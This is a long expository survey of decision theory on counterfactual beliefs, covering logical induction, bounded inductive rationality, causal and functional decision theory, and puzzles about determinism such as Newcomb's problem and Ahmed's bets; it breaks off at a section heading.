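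The agent's choice depends on its probabilities and its probabilities depend on its choice, so Taylor needs a way to make the two consistent. She uses a conditional oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether the probability of one event given another is above or below a given number. The events may include what programs that consult the oracle will do. The construction runs roughly as follows:

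1. Let the oracle answer at random, with some positive probability for every possible combination of answers. The agent then gets bad advice now and then and takes each note with positive probability, so every conditional probability is defined.
2. Work out which answers would be correct about that situation. With the two banknotes, the correct answer is always that the ten is better.
3. Find a sequence of random oracles that approaches the same limit as the corresponding sequence of corrected ones, and let the agent consult the limit.

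Taylor proves that such a limit exists and that the agent is certain to take the ten under any such limit. The agent loses nothing to exploration because the mistakes occur only in the sequence that defines the oracle. She compares the idea to trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, which requires a player's strategy to remain a best response when players make very rare mistakes.

The limit still depends on which mistakes tend to occur together. Taylor handles three actions by splitting the agent into two parts. One part chooses between the first action and handing over control, and the other chooses between the remaining two actions. A comment on the post describes how this can fail. Suppose the first part can take a payoff of 0 or hand over, and the second part can take 0.5 or 1. Suppose also that in 60% of the rare cases in which the second part takes 1, the first part has mistakenly taken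 0. The second part's conditional expectation for taking 1 is then only 0.4, so it takes 0.5. The expectation stays at 0.4 however rare the mistakes become, so even in the limit, where the first part takes 0 with probability zero, the agent gets 0.5 when it could have had 1.

### Logical induction and bets that never come due

No real computer has such an oracle, so a practical agent has to compute its own credences about what its program will do. Demski's model is the algorithm in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about the output of a long calculation or about the algorithm's own probabilities. It works like a market in which simple programs, called traders, buy and sell tickets that pay a dollar if a given statement is true. The price of a ticket is the algorithm's probability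 for the statement, and the algorithm sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If a trader detects a pattern in which statements turn out true, it profits until the prices reflect that pattern.

*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* (2018) describes how an agent that takes whichever action has the highest conditional expectation at these prices might still take the five forever. A bet on what the ten would yield is conditional, so the market cancels it if the agent takes the five. A trader with enough money can bet so heavily against the ten that its price falls to almost nothing. The agent then takes the five, so the trader loses nothing and can do the same in the next round. If the agent explored, the trader would lose money each time the agent took the ten.

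*Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, by Benson-Tilsen, describes one way to train such a market. Each trader is given a possible action and bets on what would be true if the agent took it. The agent therefore gets a separate set of probabilities for each action, but the market settles only the bets made for the action the agent actually took. A trader that bets accurately about taking the five and absurdly about taking the ten loses nothing as long as the agent takes the five. Benson-Tilsen offers the scheme as a baseline and says that it probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals.

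*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* proposes a different remedy. The agent considers several models of how its choice affects what it gets. It compares each model's prediction with the market's conditional expectation, multiplies the difference by the probability that it will act on that model, and rejects the model if the result is too large. Suppose a model correctly predicts 10 from taking the ten, the market's expectation is 0, and the agent will act on the model with probability 0.001. The weighted difference is only 0.01, so the agent keeps the model. It then relies on the model's figure instead of the market's and takes the ten, which makes the rich trader's bets come due.

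This agent's average shortfall per round, compared with an agent that uses the true model, shrinks to zero if the true model is among a finite set of candidates and passes the agent's tests. The post concedes that most of the difficulty may lie in meeting the second condition.

### Recommendations and promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) drops conditional expectations for separate actions. Its agent faces a sequence of choices. In each round, the agent takes an action, states a single estimate of the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not define what rewards the other actions would have produced.

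The agent learns from a set of hypotheses, for example all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward for following the recommendation. The agent counts as rational if it satisfies two conditions:

- It does not persistently overestimate. The average of its estimates minus its rewards must approach zero or less in the long run.
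- It has evidence against any hypothesis that it keeps rejecting. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. If this happens infinitely often, the agent must test the hypothesis infinitely often by taking the action it recommends. The hypothesis's record, which is the sum of reward minus promise over all its tests, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

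In the choice between the five and the ten, suppose the rewards are 0.5 and 1, respectively. An agent that always takes the five and estimates 0.5 doesn't overestimate. But the hypothesis "take the ten, promise 1" promises more than the agent's estimate in every round, so the agent must test it repeatedly. Each test would yield exactly the promised 1, so the hypothesis's record would stay at zero. The agent therefore has no grounds for rejecting the hypothesis and violates the second condition.

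A rational agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, so from some round on it must estimate 1. Since it may not persistently overestimate, it must also earn an average of 1 in the long run, which requires the share of rounds in which it doesn't take the ten to approach zero. The hypothesis "take the five, promise 0.9" loses 0.4 from its record with each test, so an agent with an estimate below 0.9 may keep rejecting it as long as it continues to test it occasionally.

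Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account, and in each round it bids the reward it predicts or its whole balance, whichever is lower. The highest bidder determines the agent's action and estimate, pays its bid and collects the reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance that shrinks from round to round but whose total grows without limit.

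Suppose the hypothesis "take the five, promise 0.5" starts with plenty of money, while the hypothesis "take the ten, promise 1" starts with none and receives an allowance of 0.25/n in round n. After four rounds the second hypothesis has 0.25 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) ≈ 0.52. It wins the fifth round with a bid of 0.52 and collects 1. From the sixth round on it can bid 1, and the first hypothesis cannot outbid it.

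The rich trader's trick does not work here. A hypothesis can influence the agent only by winning the auction with a promise of high reward for an action. The agent then takes that action and finds out whether the promise was true. A hypothesis that the ten is worthless promises 0 for taking it, so it loses the auction and cannot stop another hypothesis from recommending the ten.

The promises also guard against unfair tests. Suppose an agent chooses between rewards of 0.2 and 0.4 in poor rounds, and between 0.6 and 0.9 in rich rounds. One policy always takes the larger number. Another takes the smallest number above 0.5 if there is one, and otherwise the largest. If the agent tests the better policy only in poor rounds and the worse one only in rich rounds, the better policy averages 0.4 and the worse one 0.6, so the worse one looks better. But a hypothesis that recommends the larger number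 can promise 0.4 in poor rounds and 0.9 in rich ones. It keeps both promises, so the agent cannot go on rejecting it.

### Doing without beliefs about untaken actions

A rational agent of this kind compares promises with rewards it has received, so it never needs to know what reward another action would have given. Oesterheld and colleagues show the advantage with a problem in which one option always gives 0.5, and the other gives 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew all logical truths and always took the better option would face a contradiction, since whichever option it took, the other would be better. Their agent finds that the second option gives 0 whenever it takes it, so it learns to take the first without considering whether the second would have given 1.

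Many learning theories instead judge an agent by its regret, which does depend on what the alternatives would have paid. In this problem, an agent that always takes the safe 0.5 has a regret of 0.5 per round. Oesterheld and colleagues also give a version of Newcomb's problem in which minimising regret means minimising income. If the agent takes option 1 with probability p, option 1 pays 1/4 + p/2 and option 2 pays p/4 more. An agent that always takes option 1 earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, while one that always takes option 2 earns 0.25 with no regret.

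Their agent learns to take one box in the standard Newcomb problem with a perfect predictor. This follows from a theorem: if the agent can easily identify an option that pays at least a known amount whenever the agent takes it, the agent earns at least that amount on average in the long run. The option must pay that amount in test rounds too. If the predictor knows the agent's habits but cannot foresee its tests, the box may be empty when the agent tests taking only one. The theorem then no longer applies, and the agent may learn to take both boxes, like the learners that Bell and colleagues study.

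Unlike Kim and Lee's AIQI (2026), Oesterheld and colleagues' agent needs no random device. They accept that artificial agents can almost always randomise in practice, but they don't think a theory of rational choice should depend on it. They conjecture that one could also build their kind of agent from a logical inductor that explores pseudo-randomly.

### What two such agents can learn to do

When two of these agents play a game against each other many times, the criterion permits a wide range of outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for such games. For any pattern of play that gives each player more than the most it could guarantee itself with a fixed move, some pair of rational agents comes arbitrarily close to that pattern in the long run. This includes patterns in which the players coordinate their moves. Conversely, each agent averages at least its guaranteed amount,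 as long as the agents' hypotheses include the simplest fixed recommendations.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Bonanno's payoffs, each player can guarantee herself 1 by defecting. The agents may therefore learn any of several patterns of play that give each of them more than 1. They may cooperate almost always and earn about 2 each, take turns exploiting each other and earn 1.5 each, or defect 99% of the time, cooperate otherwise, and earn 1.01 each.

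The proof shows how the two agents can sustain cooperation. Both cooperate in 98% of rounds and always estimate 1.9. They use the other 2%, chosen by a shared random signal, for tests. When one agent tests a recommendation, the other defects. An agent testing the hypothesis "defect, promise 3" therefore gets only 1, and the hypothesis's record falls by 2 each time. Any other hypothesis that promises more than 1.9 also fails, since no test yields more than 1. Both agents therefore satisfy the criterion.

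Bonanno's cooperator believed that if she defected, her opponent would defect too, and nothing she saw could confirm it. These agents have a long record of defections that met with defection. But the record covers only the rounds they set aside for tests, and it does not establish what a defection would have earned in any other round. A causal decision theorist would say that it would have earned 3. Oesterheld and colleagues see the possibility of cooperation as a strength of their theory and note that standard regret-based learning methods necessarily end in defection. Their agents consider only the current round's reward, so they do not cooperate out of fear of later retaliation, as players in the usual folk theorems for repeated games may.

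### Guarantees that hold only in the long run

Both conditions concern infinite sequences, so no finite number of choices can violate them. An agent that takes the five for the first million rounds and then behaves like the auction still counts as rational. The criterion therefore can't be used to judge the choice of someone who faces Newcomb's problem once. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could specify how a bounded agent should best use its computing time on any given problem, so they require only that it learn.

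The agent also has to compute a little more than the hypotheses it judges. If a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, it could always recommend a different action and promise a reward of 1. The agent would then never take the recommended action, so it could never test the promise. The theory therefore limits what an agent may keep believing only relative to a set of hypotheses that are simpler to compute than the agent.

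The criterion also doesn't protect an agent from actions it cannot try twice. If the hypotheses include every simple program, one of them predicts a reward of 1 for stepping off a cliff. An agent that stands at the edge in every round and estimates less than 1 has to test that hypothesis by stepping off. If the fall leaves it with a reward of 0 forever, it can still meet both conditions by estimating 0 from then on and rejecting every hypothesis that predicts more, since each of them fails whenever the agent tests it.

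## Causes, chances and logic as the standard of correctness

The constraints so far compare an agent's beliefs about untaken actions with its other beliefs or with its experience. One can object more directly that the agent that takes the five-dollar note is wrong about the ten. The ten-dollar note is genuine and would have stayed genuine if the agent had taken it, so the agent would have had ten dollars. On this view, facts about the world determine which counterfactual beliefs are correct, whether or not anyone tests them. The proposed facts are about causes, chances and, in FDT, logic.

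### Causal dependence

The hypotheses that an agent averages over in David Lewis's version of CDT are called dependency hypotheses. The counterfactual expectation is

C(a) = Σ_K P(K) · V(a, K)

where V(a, K) is the value of taking a if hypothesis K is true. With the two banknotes, suppose that the agent considers only two hypotheses: either both notes pay their face value, or the ten is worthless. Then C(ten) is 10 times its credence in the first, and it takes the five whenever that credence is below one half. Only one of the hypotheses is true, so there is a fact about whether the agent is mistaken. But the formula accepts any credences over the hypotheses, so an agent with bad evidence or an odd prior can still take the five and follow CDT.

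On Lewis's account, a hypothesis such as "If the agent took the ten, it would get ten dollars" is true if the agent gets ten dollars in all the worlds most similar to ours in which it takes the ten. Which worlds are most similar depends on which similarities count. Gallow's *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* borrows an example from Frank Jackson. Two people stand on a high roof with no safety net. One says that the other would die if he jumped. The other replies that he has no death wish, so there would be a net if he jumped. Both remarks seem true, because the first speaker holds the missing net fixed and the second holds his own wish to live fixed. Causal decision theorists want the first reading, in which whatever the action does not influence stays as it is.

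Lewis tried to secure this reading by requiring the similar worlds to share our past until shortly before the action. Later events need a rule too, as a lottery example of Dorothy Edgington's shows. In Kment's version, from *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, you decline to buy ticket 17, and 17 wins a random draw. If you had bought the ticket, you would have won. But if the company had drawn the number with a second, identical machine, 17 might or might not have come up. We hold the result fixed in the first case but not in the second, probably because your purchase has no influence on the draw while the choice of machine does. Kment concludes that the most similar worlds are those that best match ours in the facts the decision does not causally affect.

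Causal graphs give similar answers by a different method. Suppose you can bet a dollar on heads. Let B be 1 if you bet and 0 if you don't, let H be 1 for heads and −1 for tails, and let W be your winnings. The equation W := B · H describes how your winnings depend on the bet and the coin. If you did not bet and the coin landed heads, you can work out what would have happened if you had bet by setting B to 1 and leaving H at 1. W is then 1, so you would have won a dollar.

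The procedure gives a definite answer for any given set of equations, but anyone can write equations that produce the answer they want. Gallow's example is an equation that makes the result of the 2016 American election depend on whether he cut his toenails that day. He therefore adds tests for a correct model. Its variables must not overlap, its equations must still hold in worlds not too different from ours where the variables on the right-hand side take other values, and it must not leave out any influence among its variables. These tests rely on similarity between worlds, which Kment explains in terms of causal influence. Gallow concedes that accepting both explanations would be circular, but he does not think the circle would be vicious.

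In ordinary cases these accounts agree, and they rule out many beliefs. By their standards, the agent with the false belief about the ten is mistaken, and so is Bonanno's cooperator if nothing connects her move to her opponent's.

### Whether causes or counterfactuals matter

People often summarise CDT as the advice to choose the action with the best effects. Kment describes a case in which this goes wrong. You can press a button before eight o'clock, and Mary will certainly press hers shortly afterwards. The first press of the day leads a government department to improve the world the next morning, and later presses do nothing. So you cause the improvement if you press, and Mary causes it if you don't. If you count only the effects of your own actions, you have a strong reason to press, but if you care about the improvement and not about who causes it, you gain nothing by pressing.

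In *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023), Brian Hedden concludes generally that an agent should ask what would happen if it acted, not what its action would cause. The answers can also differ when something would happen if the agent acted but would not be caused by the action. For example, playing poker is a way of playing cards and doesn't cause you to play cards, but wanting to play cards is a reason to play poker. Hedden presents counterfactual decision theory as a rival to CDT. Gallow replies, in the paper on counterfactual decision theory that the first section drew on, that the founders of CDT already held the view Hedden recommends.

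Hedden's argument makes the truth of counterfactuals more important, whoever is right about the label. If causes don't settle what an agent should choose, a theory of choice can't rely directly on them and needs an independent account of which counterfactuals are true.

### Chances and the informed expert

One such account uses objective chances. *Probabilities of Counterfactuals* (Bradley 2021) discusses Jim, an investor who rarely loses money and is considering ostrich futures. You think the market is a bubble. If you learned that Jim had invested, you would conclude that you were wrong about the market and that he would profit. But you also believe that if he were to invest, he would lose money. On a view developed by Brian Skyrms, your credence in a conditional about what would happen if he were to invest should be the chance of that outcome given the investment, averaged over the possible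 chances and weighted by how likely you think each is. Suppose you are 90% sure that the market is bad, with a 5% chance of a profit, and 10% sure that it is good, with a 95% chance. Your credence that Jim would profit if he invested should then be 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.14.

A coin example attributed to Sidney Morgenbesser is a problem for this view. You decline to bet on a fair coin, and it lands heads. It seems certain that if you had bet on heads, you would have won. But the coin was fair, so the chance of winning given a bet was one half, and seeing it land heads does not change that. Edgington objects that accepting one half as the right answer would justify magical thinking. Someone who rubs a rabbit's foot and then wins a lottery with 10,000 tickets would then be right to believe that without it he would almost certainly have lost.

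Bradley replaces chances with the credences of an imaginary expert. She reasons perfectly and knows, at each moment, everything that it is physically possible to have learned by then. Your credence in a counterfactual should be your estimate of her conditional credence:

P(C if A) = Σ_j P(the expert's credences are π_j) · π_j(C | A)

After the toss, the expert knows that the coin landed heads, so she is certain that a bet on heads would have won. She also knows the state of the ostrich market, so she learns nothing new about it from Jim's decision. This is how a conditional credence can give the answer a causal theorist wants. In Newcomb's problem, someone could have looked inside the opaque box, so the expert knows what it contains and expects $1,000 more from taking both boxes. An agent that adopts her expectations therefore takes both, as a CDT agent would.

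Bradley does not say what the expert should infer from what she knows. This matters when she knows that the agent did not take the action, which then has probability zero. Bradley points to frameworks such as Rényi's, but these do not determine the conditional probabilities. An expert who has examined the ten-dollar note and watched the agent take the five could therefore coherently believe that the note was worthless given that the agent took the ten. Bradley settles this in the ostrich case by having the expert judge that the market does not depend on what Jim does. This is sensible, but the expert's perfect reasoning then already includes the causal judgments that her credences were supposed to replace.

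### Had you acted otherwise

The advice to hold fixed whatever the action does not influence runs into difficulty if the laws of nature are deterministic. Two worlds that obey the same deterministic laws can differ only if they began differently, so if the past and the laws had been as they are, you would have done what you did. McNamara (2024) writes in *Causal decision theory, context, and determinism* that the standard theory of counterfactuals implies that if you had chosen otherwise, either the laws would have been violated or the distant past would have been different. Lewis accepted that the laws would have been violated, by a "miracle" just before the choice. Cian Dorr accepts that the past would have been different, in tiny ways going back to the beginning of the universe.

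An agent has no influence over the laws or the distant past, so one might expect the choice between these answers to have no practical importance. Arif Ahmed showed that it has, by letting agents bet on them. In Gallow's version of one such bet, you are certain that the laws are deterministic and that nothing ever violates them. The payoffs in dollars are:

| | No miracle | A miracle |
|---|---|---|
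| Bet a | 10 | 0 |
| Bet b | 1 | 11 |

Bet a is plainly the right one, since you are certain that it pays 10 and that the other pays 1. But if Lewis is right, whichever bet you don't take is one that you would have taken only through a miracle:

| Bet the agent is sure it will take | C(bet a) | C(bet b) | Dollars received |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Bet b has the higher expectation in both rows, so under CDT you take it. You then get the one dollar you expected, believing that bet a would have left you with nothing. You resemble the agent that takes the five-dollar note, except that your false-looking belief came from a serious theory of what makes counterfactuals true, and nobody picked it to produce the choice. Dorr's theory leads to the right choice here but fails in the same way if the bets are on the initial conditions of the universe.

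Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, asks whether someone who is confident of a deterministic theory must affirm it when only the truth is at stake, and whether someone facing a problem like Newcomb's must take two boxes. Causal decision theorists want to answer yes to both. Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, sets out Elga's proof that they can't if they apply causal decision theory in the usual way. Let D be the deterministic theory, and let H describe the initial conditions that, under D, lead you to raise your hand.

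In the first problem, you win a prize for raising your hand if D is true, and for keeping it down if D is false. In the second, you receive a million dollars if H is true, whatever you do, and an extra thousand for keeping your hand down. The argument can be put as follows:

1. Keeping your hand down has to be better in the second problem however small the extra sum is. So H must be no more likely on the supposition that you raise your hand than on the supposition that you don't.
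2. If you raise your hand and D is true, then H is true. So, supposing you raise it, D is at most as likely as H.
3. If you keep your hand down and H is true, then D is false. So, supposing you keep it down, the falsity of D is at least as likely as H.
4. Therefore D is no more likely, supposing you raise your hand, than its falsity is, supposing you don't. In the first problem, betting on D is never better than betting against it, however confident you are that D is true.

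The argument requires only that you never give any credence to two impossible combinations: D and H with a lowered hand, and D and not-H with a raised hand. It therefore applies to any way of supposing an action that meets this requirement, not just Lewis's.

### Answers that keep CDT

Fusco answers that an agent's credences change while it deliberates, so it need not act on the same credences in both problems. In her example, a woman in Hoboken can take a free bus to Secaucus. A nearly perfect predictor has left her 10 dollars in Hoboken if he predicted that she would stay, or 15 dollars in Secaucus if he predicted that she would go. She is at first 75% confident that she will stay, so she expects 7.50 dollars from staying and 3.75 from going. As she settles on staying, the amount she expects from staying rises towards 10 dollars and the amount she expects from going falls towards 0. In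 a separate problem, another predictor has put 20 dollars in her bank account if he predicted that she would stay, and she can collect 5 dollars in Secaucus. Going is worth 5 dollars more whatever she believes, so she goes, and on the way she becomes confident that the account is empty.

She starts both problems with the same credences and follows CDT in each, staying in one and going in the other. Fusco argues that an agent can likewise raise its hand to bet on D in Elga's first problem and keep it down in his second. If the agent faces both problems at once, it is in a third problem, whose payoffs are the sums of the payoffs in the first two, and CDT need not favour a lowered hand there.

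This protects CDT from the proof, but it restores some of the freedom that causal facts were supposed to remove. If the woman stays in Hoboken, she gets 10 dollars and ends up certain that she would have found nothing in Secaucus. If she goes to Secaucus, she gets 15 dollars and ends up equally certain that she would have found nothing in Hoboken. On Skyrms's account of deliberation, her initial credences decide which of these happens. Fusco prefers a more permissive version, in which the woman may talk herself into either. She writes of an agent with one option that the laws make impossible: "I can choose which option I (justifiedly!) believe it is." Fusco reports that James Joyce instead concludes that such an agent should consider only the cases in which D is false, because it has no real decision to make if D is true.

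Gallow accepts two natural thoughts, that the laws would not have been violated and that the initial conditions would have been the same, but denies that they can be combined. In his models, the truth of each depends only on whether the action influences it. A model of the first bet has variables for the bet, the miracle and the winnings. The bet doesn't influence the miracle, so when the bet is changed, the miracle still doesn't occur, and bet a wins. A model of the bet on initial conditions works the same way. But no model can include the bet, the miracle and the initial conditions together, because the last two determine the first, and Gallow allows only variables that can take any combination of values.

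Wolfgang Schwarz raises eleven objections in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. One is to the claim that the bet has no influence on the miracle. If every similar world in which you bet differently contains a miracle, and our world contains none, then whether a miracle occurs seems to depend on how you bet. Gallow avoids this by also counting as similar some worlds in which you make the same bet in a slightly different way, and these contain miracles too. Schwarz sees no independent reason to count them, since no world is more similar to ours than our own.

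Another, practical objection is that Gallow's theory doesn't settle whether to accept some simple combined bets. On the theory, you should accept a favourable bet that there is no miracle, and also one that the initial conditions are as you think. But it doesn't settle whether you should accept a single bet that both are true, though that choice hardly seems harder. Gallow replies in the comments that good bets do not always combine. You might reasonably pay 50 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if a coin you flip does not land heads, or for one that pays a dollar if it does not land tails, but not for one that pays a dollar only if it lands neither way. That combined bet is sure to lose, however, because the coin has to land one way or the other, whereas in Schwarz's case you are confident that both propositions are true.

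### Ignoring what the laws rule out

A different response is to change what the agent considers. In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) blame the standard method for assessing counterfactuals, which makes it too easy to suppose that deterministic laws are broken. Umeå University's announcement of a talk on the paper, *Law Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2020), lists three possible repairs: using an expression for the actual laws that refers to the same laws in every world, allowing impossible worlds into the account of counterfactuals, or describing causal dependence without counterfactuals. Sandgren and Williamson's companion paper, *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, separates the counterfactuals that matter to a choice from those that don't. Under its rule, a rational agent gives no weight in deliberation to outcomes it believes would violate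 the laws. In the bet above, the agent therefore gives the 11 dollars no weight and prefers bet a.

Kment generalises the idea. An agent should assess each action on the assumption that the facts its decision does not affect leave that action possible. One of Ahmed's own cases shows how this works. You are certain that determinism is true and can either raise your arm or not:

| | The past and the laws rule out raising it | They do not |
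|---|---|---|
| Raise | 10 | −1 |
| Don't raise | 1 | −10 |

Under CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals, you raise your arm, because doing so is better by 9 dollars in both columns. But if you raise it, the past did not rule that out, so you are in the right-hand column and lose a dollar. Kment considers raising your arm only in the right-hand column and keeping it down only in the left. On that comparison, raising it loses a dollar and keeping it down gains one, so you keep it down.

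In general, Kment's rule is a mixture of the two main theories. The agent uses EDT for the case in which facts beyond its influence determine what it does, uses CDT for the case in which they do not, and weights the two results by its credences. The effect on Newcomb's problem is dramatic. Take a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and suppose that the agent gives the same credence d to being determined whichever action it assesses. Taking one box is better by 979,000 dollars if it is determined and worse by 1,000 if it isn't. It therefore takes one box if

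979,000 · d > 1,000 · (1 − d)

that is, if d is above about 0.001. A causal decision theorist who follows Kment has to be more than 99.8% sure that nothing determines her choice before she can take both boxes. Solomon, in *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism*, doubts that Sandgren and Williamson's rule always favours two boxes either, though they hope that it does.

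Kment's rule also has odd results about laws. Suppose you want to say something true about a deterministic theory L, and there are three possibilities. With probability 0.6, L is true and the past determines that you will deny it. With probability 0.1, L is true and the past determines that you will affirm it. With probability 0.3, L is false and nothing determines what you say. You can affirm L only in the second and third cases, so an affirmation has a probability of 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25 of being true. You can deny L only in the first and third cases, so a denial has a probability of 0.3 / 0.9, or one third, of being true. Kment accepts that you should deny L, although you are 70% sure that it is true.

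The rule also does not cover an agent that is certain the past rules out its taking the ten-dollar note. The agent cannot assess taking the ten on the assumption that the past leaves this possible, because it gives that assumption probability zero. The conditional expectation is therefore undefined, as it is for an agent that knows what it will do.

Lewis, Dorr, Gallow and Kment can agree on every past and future event, and on every law, and still disagree about what an action that nobody takes would have led to. These differences are too small to matter in everyday choices, but they determine the choice in Ahmed's and Elga's problems.

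### What would follow from a different output

FDT needs even stranger counterfactuals. A deterministic person would have acted differently in a world with a slightly different past, but a fixed program gives the same output on the same input in every possible world. There is therefore no most similar world in which the output differs, so FDT has to specify, through its graph of logical dependence, which other facts would change along with the output.

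An exact copy shows how much depends on this. Two computers run the same program on the same input and play the Prisoner's Dilemma with Bonanno's payoffs: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector whose opponent gets 0. The program knows all this. Everyone agrees that the two moves will match. The program may nevertheless make either of two assumptions about how its copy's output depends on its own, where q is its credence that the copy will cooperate:

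| If this program's output were different | C(cooperate) | C(defect) | Choice | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the copy's output would be different too | 2 | 1 | cooperate | 2 |
| the copy's output would be the same as it is | 2q | 2q + 1 | defect | 1 |

On the second assumption, the program defects whatever q is. Once it knows that it will defect, it also knows that its copy will, so it expects a payoff of 1 and gets it. On the first assumption, it cooperates, expects 2 and gets 2. Both versions are correct about the payoff of the action they choose, and neither will ever see its move differ from its copy's. An unsure program with credence r in the first assumption expects 2r − 1 more from cooperating than from defecting, so it cooperates if r is above one half.

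Yudkowsky and Soares would choose the first assumption, because the two machines compute one function and a different output from it would appear on both. A causal decision theorist supposes instead that this machine produces a different move, as it might if a cosmic ray struck it, while the other machine carries on as before. Both descriptions fit the facts about the machines, but the agent's decision is the function's output in the first and a physical event in the second.

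It is clear what FDT requires when the other system is an exact copy of the agent, but in other cases we must first settle whether the two systems compute the same function. William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign means the same thing there as here, the machine computes the negative of each sum, but if its users read the sign the other way round, it computes what ours does. MacAskill argues that nothing physical in the two machines determines which function the foreign one computes, so FDT's advice may depend on how people interpret symbols. A defender can reply that an agent cares about how well one system's behaviour predicts the other's, which a change of notation does not affect. But this reply appeals to correlation,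 and FDT was supposed to ignore correlations that do not come from a shared procedure, such as the one in the smoking lesion problem.

Attempts to derive logical dependence from something more basic have not succeeded. One of Soares and Fallenstein's two attempts needs someone to supply the graph. The other searches for proofs, and it incorrectly evaluated an action that another agent provably never takes. The proposal based on differential privacy gave different answers depending on its starting information.

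### Whether FDT outperforms its rivals

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that agents who follow it end up better off. Two critics offer cases in which these agents seem to end up worse off. In MacAskill's case, you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will kill you painfully if you take that box, and the right box is empty but costs 100 dollars to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that you would take the right box, and she left a note saying so. If she had predicted that you would take the left box, she would have left it empty. If you follow FDT, you take the left box and die.

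FDT's defenders answer that the cases without a bomb should count too. An agent whose policy is to take the left box almost always finds it empty and saves 100 dollars. By that count, the policy is better unless the agent would pay more than 10²⁶ dollars to avoid the bomb. MacAskill argues that the agent can see the bomb, so it is not in one of those other cases.

Schwarz's main example, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), is a man deciding whether to have children. He knows that children would make him miserable, but he would rather exist in misery than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were to have no children, he would probably never have been born, so if he follows FDT, he has children and is miserable. If he follows CDT, he has none and lives happily. A defender of FDT can say that if father and son use the same procedure,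 a son who would choose to have no children would never have been born, because his father would have made the same choice. Schwarz can answer that the son already exists and that nothing he does now can change that.

In both cases, the two sides agree about what each agent receives but disagree about which agents to compare. Among agents who face the same bomb, or sons who have all been born, those who follow FDT do worse. They do better if one compares procedures instead and lets the predictor's forecast or the father's decision vary with the procedure. This second comparison assumes that the forecast or decision would have been different if the procedure had been, which is the claim that FDT and CDT disagree about.

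Part of the argument for FDT does not need this claim. Two copies that cooperate earn 2 each, and two that defect earn 1 each. Someone who wants to build a pair of machines that will earn as much as possible in this game should therefore build a pair that cooperates. A causal decision theorist will agree, because the builder's choice causes both moves. But it does not follow that a machine already playing would have earned less by defecting.

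FDT's formula produces the good result, a payoff of 2, only if the program's graph links its output to its copy's. If the copy's output does not depend on the program's in the graph, the program can apply the formula without error, defect, and earn 1. The accurate models that Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate for their comparisons include such links, so whoever draws the graph has already decided what the copy or the predictor would have done. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have not established that FDT is optimal. To do so, they would need a single method for drawing the graph in every problem of some class, fixed before anyone knows which graph would give the highest payoff.

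## Treating beliefs about alternatives as subjective or dispensable

Some theorists reply that decision theory doesn't need such a method, because its task is only to work out which choice is best given what an agent believes. Others let counterfactual beliefs vary from agent to agent within limits, or deny that these beliefs should guide choice at all.

### Blaming the beliefs

Decision theory starts from a function that takes an action and a state of the world and returns a consequence. Di Tillio, Gilboa and Samuelson (2011), in *The Predictive Role of Counterfactuals*, remark that theorists usually do not discuss this function, although much of the practical work of deciding is finding out what the consequences would be. If finding out the consequences is separate from choosing among actions, the agent that takes the five-dollar note is mistaken about banknotes, and changing its decision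 rule would be the wrong repair. A rule that ignored the agent's belief that a note was worthless would prevent this error, but would also make the agent pick up forgeries it had correctly identified.

This reply needs a standard that the belief about the ten violates, since the agent's credences are coherent and nothing it has seen contradicts them. A defender can say that good reasoning requires more than avoiding contradiction. If the agent has watched other people spend ten-dollar notes, it should expect to be able to spend one too. That seems right for banknotes but helps less in Newcomb's problem, where people with the same evidence disagree about what the other choice would have yielded. It also fails when the agent's belief about the ten comes from a self-fulfilling proof, because that belief is true and validly proved, so the fault must lie in how the agent uses it.

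We might instead reject a belief because of its results. In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, Chris Leong (2021) asks why agents don't construct crazy counterfactuals, such as expecting the world to explode if they publish a blog post, and answers that agents who did so would do worse. But this is itself a claim about what would happen, and it relies on a view about which worlds are possible. An agent will compare ways of deciding by using the set of possible worlds it already accepts, and will conclude that agents who accept the same set decide best. For example, the agent that takes the five would predict ruin for anyone in its situation who believed something different about the ten.

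Leong accepts the circularity, arguing that a circular justification may be better than none. A commenter objects that we reject most of the infinitely many circular arguments, such as "you owe me £1,000 because you owe me £1,000". Testing the beliefs on a range of toy problems doesn't remove the circularity because, as *Should you go with your best guess?* points out, we would first need beliefs about which toy problems resemble the real ones.

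*Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, a reply to Leong, proposes a solution based on evolution. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and the world determines how each of them fares, so nobody has to imagine the results. Similarly, if a hundred agents hold different beliefs about ten-dollar notes, the ones that take the ten end up with more money. The reply predicts that such selection would favour agents that reason causally. In Newcomb's problem, however, selection by winnings would favour agents that take one box, and causal decision theorists deny that those winnings are evidence of a good choice.

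### Coherence without a correct answer

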